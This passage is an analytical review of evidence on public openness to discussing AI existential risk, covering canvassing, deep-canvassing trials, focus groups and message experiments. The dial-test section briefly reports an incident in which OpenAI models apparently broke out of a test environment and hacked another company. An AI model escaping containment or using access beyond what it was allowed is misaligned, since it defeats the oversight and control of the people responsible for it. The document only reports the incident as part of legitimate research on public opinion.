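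Chance can't explain a result that lopsided. If the 96 had been a random sample, the true share would probably be below about 7%. But the order of the questions may have mattered. The canvasser first asked whether anyone should develop superhuman AI, and asked only those who said yes to choose among options on speed and regulation. Someone with mild doubts might say no to the first question and never hear the option that suited her best. The canvasser acknowledged this but thought it unlikely to explain the result, because even those who said yes overwhelmingly wanted serious regulation.

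The canvasser also had serious trouble with a question about whether respondents would be more or less likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some people missed the word "limits". They said that they hated AI and never used it, then answered that they would be much less likely to vote for such a politician. The canvasser began repeating the phrase. An earlier version said "controls" instead of "limits", and at least one person thought it meant politicians getting control over the AIs. Others understood the question but answered "less likely" because they distrusted all politicians.

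These mistakes also matter for the volunteer's claim. When someone who hated AI missed the word "limits", a pollster would have recorded the wrong answer, but the canvasser had just heard the person complain about AI and could tell that something was wrong. Conversation can reveal a misunderstanding that a questionnaire would miss, though only if the canvasser is looking for one.

It also gives the canvasser more influence over the result. Reading out every option confused people, so the canvasser usually let them answer freely and then offered the two or three closest choices. If someone rambled and wouldn't choose, the canvasser picked the option that seemed to fit best or recorded "don't know". When answers seemed inconsistent, the canvasser sometimes explained further. The canvasser worried about noticing some kinds of confusion more quickly than others, which would unintentionally bias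 the results.

The canvasser's choices also affected who took part. In parks, the advice to new helpers was to approach "whoever looks like they might be open to chat". At doors, the best time was after 5pm, when lit windows showed who was at home. The canvasser didn't enter apartment buildings, where many New Yorkers live. The account of the survey describes these problems but doesn't say how many people refused, so the share of people willing to talk can't be calculated.

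The most useful evidence of openness comes from people with no particular interest in AI. A few had never heard of it, so the canvasser explained it with examples such as self-driving cars, and they still took part. One of the friends who helped had canvassed for a political candidate before. This friend found that people in the park were surprised and intrigued by the questions and that some seemed eager to give their opinion. A couple of respondents feared for their own lives or their children's. Another, who was as open to the conversation as anyone, told the canvasser not to worry because, she said, humans exist in twelve or more dimensions, where everything that will happen has already happened.

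### Other campaigners' experience

The *Flyering Guide* from PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, collects advice from volunteers who hand out flyers. It tells volunteers to expect more refusals than acceptances. It warns that mentioning existential risk at the start "can be a turn-off", and suggests beginning with the gap between what experts say about AI and what most people know. If a passer-by has a different worry about AI, the guide advises building on it rather than correcting it. It also recommends putting a sign on the pavement, partly because uninterested people will then avoid the volunteer. This saves effort, but it would distort any count of people willing to talk.

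One PauseAI organiser roughly estimated that between a quarter and half of the people a street campaigner talks to would be receptive to the idea of existential risk or would already have heard of it. The organiser expected that most of the others wouldn't argue, but would pay visibly more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). In this organiser's experience, the people who are most suspicious at first think the campaigner is *in favour* of AI, and the most resistant believe that social change is impossible. These are impressions, with no published tally behind them, but they fit the volunteer's account quite well if many of the 90% who stayed for the conversation were nodding politely.

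Evidence from outside the United States is even scarcer. PauseAI volunteers handed out flyers in Marseille in November 2023, and PauseAI says people in most parts of the world are extremely polite to flyerers. That politeness makes it harder to tell whether people are interested.

Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, had a harder time, even with friends and family. He was struck by how difficult it was to convince an average person that catastrophic risk was more than science fiction. Some told him that people always fear new technology and the catastrophe never comes. Others said that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone. He thanked his friends and family for letting him talk about AI for months, including any who were "just too polite to tell me to stop".

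His experience doesn't contradict the volunteer's, because he had a harder goal. He wanted people to accept an argument about catastrophe, while the volunteer wanted them to share an alarm and consider a candidate. His relatives may have been perfectly willing to keep talking. He also wrote before the volunteer's shifts, and opinion of AI worsened in between.

Humans in Control, an American group founded in January 2026, is trying to turn such conversations into lasting organisation. It discusses jobs, scams and child safety alongside the possibility of AI that humans can't control. The group considers the volunteer teams it has formed proof that people are willing to take part, but says it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay and build teams of their own.

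### What trials of doorstep conversations have found

None of these campaigners could compare the people they talked to with similar people they hadn't. Researchers have made this comparison in trials of deep canvassing on other subjects. Deep canvassers hold long, non-judgemental conversations in which they ask voters about their own lives and mostly listen.

The method began after 52% of California voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage in 2008. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, Dave Fleischer of the Los Angeles LGBT Center sent canvassers to the neighbourhoods where his side had lost most heavily to ask people why they had voted as they did. The canvassers had thousands of conversations and found that people were willing to talk. Voters who will discuss same-sex marriage with someone from the losing side would probably discuss many other subjects, so their willingness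 to talk about AI may depend as much on how they are approached as on the subject.

The first famous study of whether such conversations changed minds, by LaCour and Green, appeared in *Science*, which retracted it in 2015. Two of the researchers who had helped to debunk it, Broockman and Kalla (2016), then ran their own trial with canvassers in Miami who wanted to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They invited 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey that seemed unrelated to any campaign, and 1,825 did so. They then randomly assigned these people, by household, to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling.

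Only 501 people came to the door, and they may differ from those who didn't. The placebo kept the comparison fair. Canvassers in both groups knocked in the same way and confirmed the voter's name before starting either conversation, so the researchers could compare the two groups using only people who had answered the door.

The main conversation lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Follow-up surveys, again disguised as general opinion research, went out from three days to three months later. Voters who had talked about transgender people rated them about ten points higher on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of warmth towards a group, than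 voters who had talked about recycling. The difference lasted for three months. First-time and experienced canvassers were both effective, as were transgender and non-transgender canvassers.

The researchers also asked about a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and the groups' answers didn't differ in the first two follow-ups. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender". When they added a definition to the question, they found that the conversation had raised support by 0.36 points on a scale from –3 to +3. A trial on AI could miss an effect in the same way if its survey asked about "loss of control" without defining it.

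In Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), the two researchers pointed out that the retraction had left the original idea unproven but had not disproven it. The campaigners' reports on AI risk are likewise neither proven nor disproven, though nobody suspects the campaigners of fraud.

Later trials suggest that deep canvassing can work on other issues, but that the effects don't always last. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) describes three more experiments by the same pair, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. The pair again found lasting reductions in hostile attitudes. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) tested conversations about jails and policing. Support for jailing fewer people had risen a week later, but the effect was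 weaker after an opposing message and after six months.

These results may not carry over to AI, because most of the conversations were about a group of people whom the voter could learn to see differently. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) found support in particular for having voters hear about the experiences of someone from the group. Canvassers can't tell such a story about human extinction, because no one has lived through it. They could talk about someone who lost a job to AI, but that might increase concern only about jobs.

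The volunteer in Manhattan also used a different method from deep canvassers, who spend much of their time getting voters to talk about their own experience. The volunteer chose the subject and talked about it "on my terms". The trials therefore offer little support for the claim that these conversations won votes.

### A field trial on AI risk

No one appears to have run a comparable trial on AI risk. Researchers could test whether a doorstep conversation changes opinion by closely following the Miami design. They would recruit registered voters for a general survey, with a few questions about AI among dozens on other subjects, and randomly assign each household to a conversation about AI risk or about recycling. They would survey both groups again weeks and months later without mentioning the visit. The questions would have to ask about the harm itself rather than AI in general.

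Studies shouldn't rely on participants to judge how much their own views have changed. In a pilot study by Wilson, 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four texts about AI risk and then rated how it had affected their concern. 79% reported an increase. But because the pilot had no untreated comparison group, it can't separate real persuasion from a demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants.

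The trial would have to be large. Suppose that 50% of the recycling group support safety testing, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% in the AI group. By the usual standard, which tolerates a 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect when there is none, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Rounding up gives about 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 people who have both answered the door and completed the later survey. In Miami, 385 people did both at three months. At Miami's rates, a trial on AI would need to invite about 570,000 voters, enrol 15,000 and reach 4,200 at their doors. Ten minutes with each would take 700 hours, not counting walking and unanswered doors. That is more than four times as long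 as the volunteer had spent canvassing since 2020.

Researchers could reduce these numbers by using each person's answers from the first survey to predict the later ones. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, roughly half as many people would be enough. Omitting the placebo would make the effect harder to detect. In Miami, about 27% of the people in the trial came to the door, so without a placebo group the researchers would have had to compare everyone they had assigned, including the 73% who never talked to a canvasser. A five-point effect among those who talked would then look like 1.4 points.

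Another way to save money is to have a chatbot hold the conversations. *Deep canvassing using AI* reports a trial in which 1,111 American adults talked to an AI about immigration or a neutral topic. Immediately afterwards, the immigration group showed less prejudice and more support for pro-immigration policies, though the effects were small (about 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations). A similar trial could test arguments about AI risk cheaply, but it wouldn't show whether people would stop in the street to hear them, and hearing a warning about AI from an AI might itself affect how people respond.

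The volunteer's actual claim, that voters are open to talking about existential risk, would be much easier to test. A canvasser could greet each passer-by with a randomly chosen opening line about jobs, losing control of AI, or an unrelated topic such as rents. If 5% stopped for one line and 10% for another, about 430 passers-by per line would usually be enough to detect the difference, and the canvasser might reach them all in a few busy afternoons. A second person, standing far enough away not to put anyone off, would count everyone the canvasser addressed, including those who refused, and time how long the others stayed. Before each conversation ended, the canvasser would ask what the person imagined going wrong.

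## Public talks and focus groups

People at a lecture or in a focus group have already agreed to listen, often for an hour or more, so these settings reveal little about how many voters would stop to talk to a canvasser about AI risk. They are more useful for learning how people respond to a long explanation of the danger, and whether anyone brings up loss of control before a moderator does.

### A book talk at Harvard

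In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He spent about 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that today's language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

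*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that audience members could fill in before and after the event by scanning a code. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents chose one of seven bands and were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore choose a high band and still think either outcome unlikely.

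About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of them. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because a median can jump a whole band when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

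People who said they had known less beforehand moved further:

| Heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all. Two self-described experts moved down and none moved up, but two people are too few to show a pattern. Among the 15 newcomers, nine moved up and none moved down, which is stronger evidence of a shift.

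However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only in the second survey. Someone who arrived thinking he knew the arguments might hear several that surprised him, and afterwards say he had known only a little. His change of mind would then have caused the low rating. The researchers could have avoided this by asking before the talk.

Random wavering can't explain why so many more people moved up than down. The news can't explain it either, because only about an hour passed between the surveys. But part of the shift could be a demand effect, because anonymity only partly removes the pressure to give the answer the speaker would like.

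Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again later, so nobody knows whether the six-point rise lasted even a few days. A second survey a month later, with no mention of the talk, would have given people less reason to please the speaker. News during that month could also have changed some minds, so the researchers would have needed a control group, ideally people who had wanted to come but had lost a lottery for seats.

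The audience is a bigger problem for applying the result to voters, because these people chose to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted since then, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Nearly half of the 89 had already heard a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts.

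The matched results also leave out 40 people who completed only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to 22%. Soares and Kestin acknowledge the self-selected audience and the social pressure. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk about his own book, so a study by someone with nothing to promote would be more convincing.

The result is slight evidence against the theory that people recoil from hearing about extinction, since hardly anyone in this audience was less worried after hearing about it for an hour. But the people most likely to recoil probably didn't attend.

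### Dial tests with liberals and conservatives

In July and August 2026, Engagious tested messages about AI risk with liberal men, liberal women, conservative men and conservative women. It used dial tests, in which participants continuously adjust a dial or on-screen slider to show how they feel about a message as they listen. Researchers can then see which sentences people responded well or badly to, whereas an ordinary survey at the end would record only their overall impression.

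People's immediate reactions may change once they have had time to think. In *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI, respondents rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages from moment to moment on a scale of 0 to 100. Hopeful messages that named nobody responsible and offered no concrete plan scored well as people listened, but "collapsed on reflection".

Engagious doesn't say who paid for its tests. Its *Swing Voter Project* describes the firm as a consultancy that refines messages for clients. If a client commissioned this work, it probably wanted stricter rules on AI, because Engagious presents its main finding as "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". The firm also doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, so readers have to trust its description of how strongly people reacted.

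The script for the first round used warnings of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies (Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei) as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of its kind.

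Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. What had sounded like conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives. Engagious had expected that it would need to start with present harms, much as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends after its own message testing. It hadn't expected that people would also need a real example before they took catastrophe seriously.

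The incident may not explain all of the improvement. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction, and participants began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Perhaps sceptics relaxed after hearing that admission. To isolate the effect of the incident, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to hear otherwise identical scripts with and without it.

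If Engagious is right, it matters that the volunteer in Manhattan was canvassing before the incident. Liberals were already fairly receptive in the first round, so the volunteer may have had an easier time than a canvasser in a conservative town would have had that spring.

Participants also supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted the rules would work, because companies might ignore them or the government might enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

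This supports the volunteer's argument that people don't have to share a fear of extinction to back the same policies. But it also means support for a kill switch is poor evidence that someone fears losing control of AI.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which fared badly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. The script may be as much to blame as its optimism, because Engagious thought many of the arguments were weak, and the best advocates for optimism might have chosen others.

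### Whether people bring up loss of control themselves

The dial-test script mentioned catastrophe, so the tests don't show whether participants already had it in mind. To find out, a moderator has to ask an open question and see whether anyone brings it up.

For the Swing Voter Project, Engagious and the research firm Sago hold monthly online focus groups with people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Donald Trump in 2024. The groups cover many subjects, so they should attract fewer AI enthusiasts than a book talk does. In August 2025, a moderator asked 11 Georgia voters about their hopes and worries for AI. Sago reports that one worried "it'll take over the world" and then immediately mentioned jobs. Another said, "It destroys humanity." A third worried about AI becoming "overly sentient". Still, eight of the 11 called themselves supporters of AI.

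These voters raised existential risk without a canvasser suggesting it, more than six months before the Manhattan volunteer's shifts. Their answers are hard to reconcile with a claim by a reader of the volunteer's post that ordinary people think of AI takeover only when discussing a film. But the answers were very short, and "It destroys humanity" could mean extinction or that people will stop talking to each other, which several others in the group feared.

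In May 2026, the project talked to 12 voters in North Carolina. *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to back Democrats* (Lopez, 2026) reports that most had fears about what AI would do to jobs and to "humanity writ large". One participant, Steve M., said he would ideally like AI "shut down". Since he didn't expect that, he wanted world leaders to regulate it together, and many of the others agreed. Rich Thau, the president of Engagious, who moderated the groups, thought the voters were "profoundly concerned" but felt they could do little themselves.

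The North Carolina voters were prompted, though, by a video of students booing every mention of AI at a graduation ceremony (Liasson 2026, *What swing voters in North Carolina have to say about Trump*). One man responded by talking about young people who had learned to code and now found that nobody needed them. A clip of anxious graduates would naturally lead to a discussion about jobs, and might also have made participants more negative about AI in general.

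Loss of control came up more often in a group of 15 independent voters in March 2026. Independent Center's *Independent Voters Are Telling Us the Truth About AI* (2026) lists it as one of the three main worries, along with deepfakes and lost jobs. Rochel, a 21-year-old from New York, said she worried most that "we will no longer be able to control it", then added that "the elites" would be running it. Daquan, a 24-year-old from Michigan, feared AI would become more emotionally intelligent than people, until "it just has us".

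Daquan was thinking of the machine itself. Rochel seems to have moved within two sentences from fearing a machine that nobody controls to fearing one that the wrong people control. The second fear also fit the message of the group's host, the Independent Center, which campaigns for voters outside the two main parties. The center described distrust of AI insiders and distrust of Washington as the same problem, and it may have chosen quotations that supported this view.

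Rochel's second fear was even more prominent in British groups. *UK Compass* also drew on five focus groups, and people in every one returned unprompted to the question of who would benefit. Asked that question, a participant named Mira answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires."

Groups this small can show that an idea exists but not how common it is. The best available estimate comes from Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which 1,087 American adults answered open questions aloud into a microphone. They did so between 23 March and 3 April 2026, close to the time of the volunteer's shifts. The first question was how they felt about artificial intelligence. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes. "A few" people remarked that even those who build AI don't seem to be in control of it.

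That remark is almost exactly what the volunteer was telling voters in Manhattan, so some Americans had come to this view on their own. But even if "a few" meant ten people, they would be about 1% of the sample. Others may have had the same worry but mentioned something else, because people answering a broad question tend to say what comes to mind first. The result suggests that few voters would bring up loss of control themselves, but it doesn't show how many would be willing to discuss it if a canvasser raised it.

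The moderator chose AI as the subject in all these groups, but elsewhere voters have raised it themselves. According to Campaign Trend Podcast's *AI on the Ballot*, researchers went to rural Nebraska expecting to hear about the economy and found a deep fear of AI. It had less to do with jobs or data centres than with trust, truth and a threatened way of life. In Raw Story's *Pollster reveals fight flying under radar that's enraging swing voters*, the Republican pollster Sarah Longwell said data centres come up "all the time" in her focus groups. One Georgia woman in those groups called their effect "devastating". A canvasser could easily start a conversation with her about AI, but moving from her county's data centre to human extinction would take effort.

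### Citizens' panels and deliberative polls

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days learning about AI, discussing it and writing proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes counts of refusals, which the canvassers in New York never published. The organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 (about 10%) completed a short survey and 177 (2.5%) were willing and available to attend. Because attending took four days, the 2.5% figure is weak evidence of how many people would talk about AI for ten minutes.

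When the survey asked directly about loss of control, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were as concerned about job losses. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of all choices and preventing unemployment received 9%.

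Yet the assembly did not include loss of control among the five issues it picked for itself. It chose work, the role of the state, access and education, telling human work from AI work, and responsible use. Participants may have found it easier to write proposals about retraining than about loss of control. The experts they heard may also have influenced the choice, since they covered topics such as how AI works, the resources it needs and Switzerland's digital independence.

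Some of the fear remained. At the end, the participants' spontaneous remarks went into a preamble under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", with a call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. This is a milder idea than existential risk, but it concerns the machines themselves rather than the people who own them.

Researchers at Stanford University have organised several deliberative polls, in which participants answer questions before and after studying and discussing a subject. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in October 2025, with separate control groups of 273 and 67. The agenda covered AI that makes predictions and decisions about people in employment, healthcare and housing. It didn't include loss of control, so the poll can't show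 how people would have reacted to that topic.

A forum the following month was a little more relevant, because its subject was AI agents. It involved 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as protections for privacy or user control.

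Organisers can underestimate how much the public has to say. Those running an online discussion of AI in Finnish public services wondered whether citizens would find the subject too difficult or remote, but citizens proposed more than 560 statements, according to Sitra's *Key findings from the analysis of the Voxit discussion*. However, a few keen people could have written many of these, and rules for public services are easier to discuss than human extinction.

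Hearing more about AI doesn't always make people more worried. On average, the Swiss participants viewed AI more favourably after their four days. In a deliberative poll described by Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, people studied the use of AI in refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole decisions. They became more supportive of these uses, and the study had a control group. At Harvard, people heard a case that AI could cause human extinction and became more worried. What people hear probably matters more than how long they listen. No deliberative poll appears to have covered extinction using briefing materials that both worried and unworried experts had approved. Such a poll could show whether the Harvard audience had responded to the arguments or to a persuasive speaker.

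## Experiments on how the risk is described

A canvasser has a sentence or two before a passer-by decides whether to stop. Some campaigners believe that mentioning extinction at that point puts off people who would have talked if the canvasser had mentioned jobs or children instead. Others believe that people respond well to hearing about extinction directly. Published experiments test part of this by measuring beliefs, intentions and occasionally petition signatures, but none appears to have measured whether people would stay and talk.

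### The case against leading with extinction

The Seismic Foundation, which works to mobilise the public over AI, and two partner organisations argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction fail for three psychological reasons.

People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview, often by dismissing whatever reminded them. "Everyone dies" might therefore catch a passer-by's attention and then lose it. People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large after a year, but most people would guess a far lower number, so a warning that AI could quickly improve itself beyond human control feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most easily with things they can relate to their own lives. Most parents can imagine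 their child confiding in a chatbot, which makes that risk easier to relate to than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

Seismic borrowed all three ideas from research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these ideas apply to AI.

Its evidence about AI itself consists of search data, polls and a message test. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. This suggests that a particular tragedy can interest people in regulation when general warnings have not. The search data are weak evidence that people recoil from extinction, because someone can be willing to discuss a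 subject they have never searched for.

The polling evidence is less clear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, cites a Seismic survey in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic's own paper describes this concern as steady at around 60% in various polls. The two accounts can't both describe the same trend, though they may be based on different survey questions.

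Fear of death is also a poor explanation for the message test results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which remind people just as forcefully that they could die, did better than messages about existential risk. The paper gives *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as an example of successful campaigning, and explains that the danger felt real to viewers because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that extinction from AI feels less real because it has no precedent, and a precedent could still appear. In the dial tests, people found catastrophe more convincing once the script included a real incident.

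### What Seismic's message test can show

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Seismic surveyed 1,063 Americans through five online panels. It wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. On average, each person saw each message just over three times.

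Of the six themes, jobs scored highest and children also scored highly. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and respondents tended to reject the other three. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower the average considerably. This happened to the mental health theme, where respondents disliked a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. The paper argues that the theme mattered more than the wording, but three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

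The method, known as maximum difference scaling, stops people from calling everything very important, but it shows only how messages rank against each other. A message's score is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, divided by the number of times people saw it. Suppose researchers test four messages in two towns, and everyone in both towns finds the jobs message the most compelling and the extinction message the least. The researchers then send each message to a separate random group and count how many more people contact their representative than in a control group that gets no message.

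| Message | Score in both towns | Extra people who act, per 100, first town | Extra people who act, per 100, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +1 | 12 | 3 |
| Children | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Weapons | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Extinction | −1 | 9 | −2 |

The extinction message comes last in both towns, but it persuades nine people in every 100 in the first and puts off two in the second. The scores are the same in both towns because they depend only on the order of the messages. They must also add up to zero if people see each message equally often, so some messages will score below zero even when all of them work.

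Seismic had no control group like the one in the example, so its test can't show which town America resembles. The test also relied on people to judge what would move them, and they can be wrong about that. In a climate study described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent ones did better when the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 people.

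Even jobs, the theme that performed best, may not move people to act. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

### What extinction stories do to people's beliefs

Three experiments with control groups are better evidence of whether people reject extinction messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a different objection, that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a volunteer panel, in February, May and June 2024.

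One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have.

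| What people rated | Scale | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
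| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

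The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second study, which narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post from the AI safety side, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi are more cautious and report no consistent evidence for it.

The first two rows matter more for the volunteer's claim. Among participants who read about extinction, ratings of whether AI could cause it rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If reminders of death made people defensive, these ratings should have been no higher than the control group's, and perhaps lower. The effect is small, but participants read only five headlines. However, they were paid to read, unlike a passer-by.

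The experiments also support part of Seismic's case. Participants thought AI was much less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone with these views could easily choose a jobs message over an extinction message and still become more worried after reading about extinction.

A longer text can change opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were human affects readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed Americans before and after a long reading task, and kept the 815 responses from people who passed a comprehension test. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read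 that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Similar pairs of texts covered the systems that recommend films and products.

The choice of language made little difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A canvasser probably doesn't need to worry much about saying that AI "thinks", at least in a single conversation.

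A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. The researchers included it to check that a single session could change people's opinions. Afterward, readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to measure the strength of the evidence for these changes, not their size. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times more probable.

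The result on loss of control, the subject closest to the volunteer's, was inconclusive, possibly because the group was small and the researchers asked different questions about control before and after. They also compared readers only with their own earlier answers, so a demand effect could explain some of the changes they found. If the fall in confidence is real, it could cause trouble for a candidate like Bores, because voters who doubt that safety tests work might see little point in a politician who promises them. Those voters might instead demand stricter tests.

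A third study suggests that people respond to a future danger if the story is vivid enough. For an honours project led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. For each harm, one version of the story described an individual victim and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story increased concern, but the stories about individuals increased it more. Participants may have reported more concern partly because they thought the researchers expected it, but the gap between versions is harder to explain that way, because both warned of the same harm.

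The most compelling story in Ward's project was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. So a story can engage people even if it involves death and the harm hasn't happened yet. Such a story is harder to write about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that when everyone dies, there is no survivor to root for and nobody to rescue. A writer could still follow one person through the early stages of a disaster, as many novelists have done.

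In Wilson's pilot study, 52% of those who read a three-minute article on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) said they were moderately or much more concerned afterwards. If his 100 participants were split evenly among the four texts, that is 13 of 25 people.

### Telling people it will happen soon

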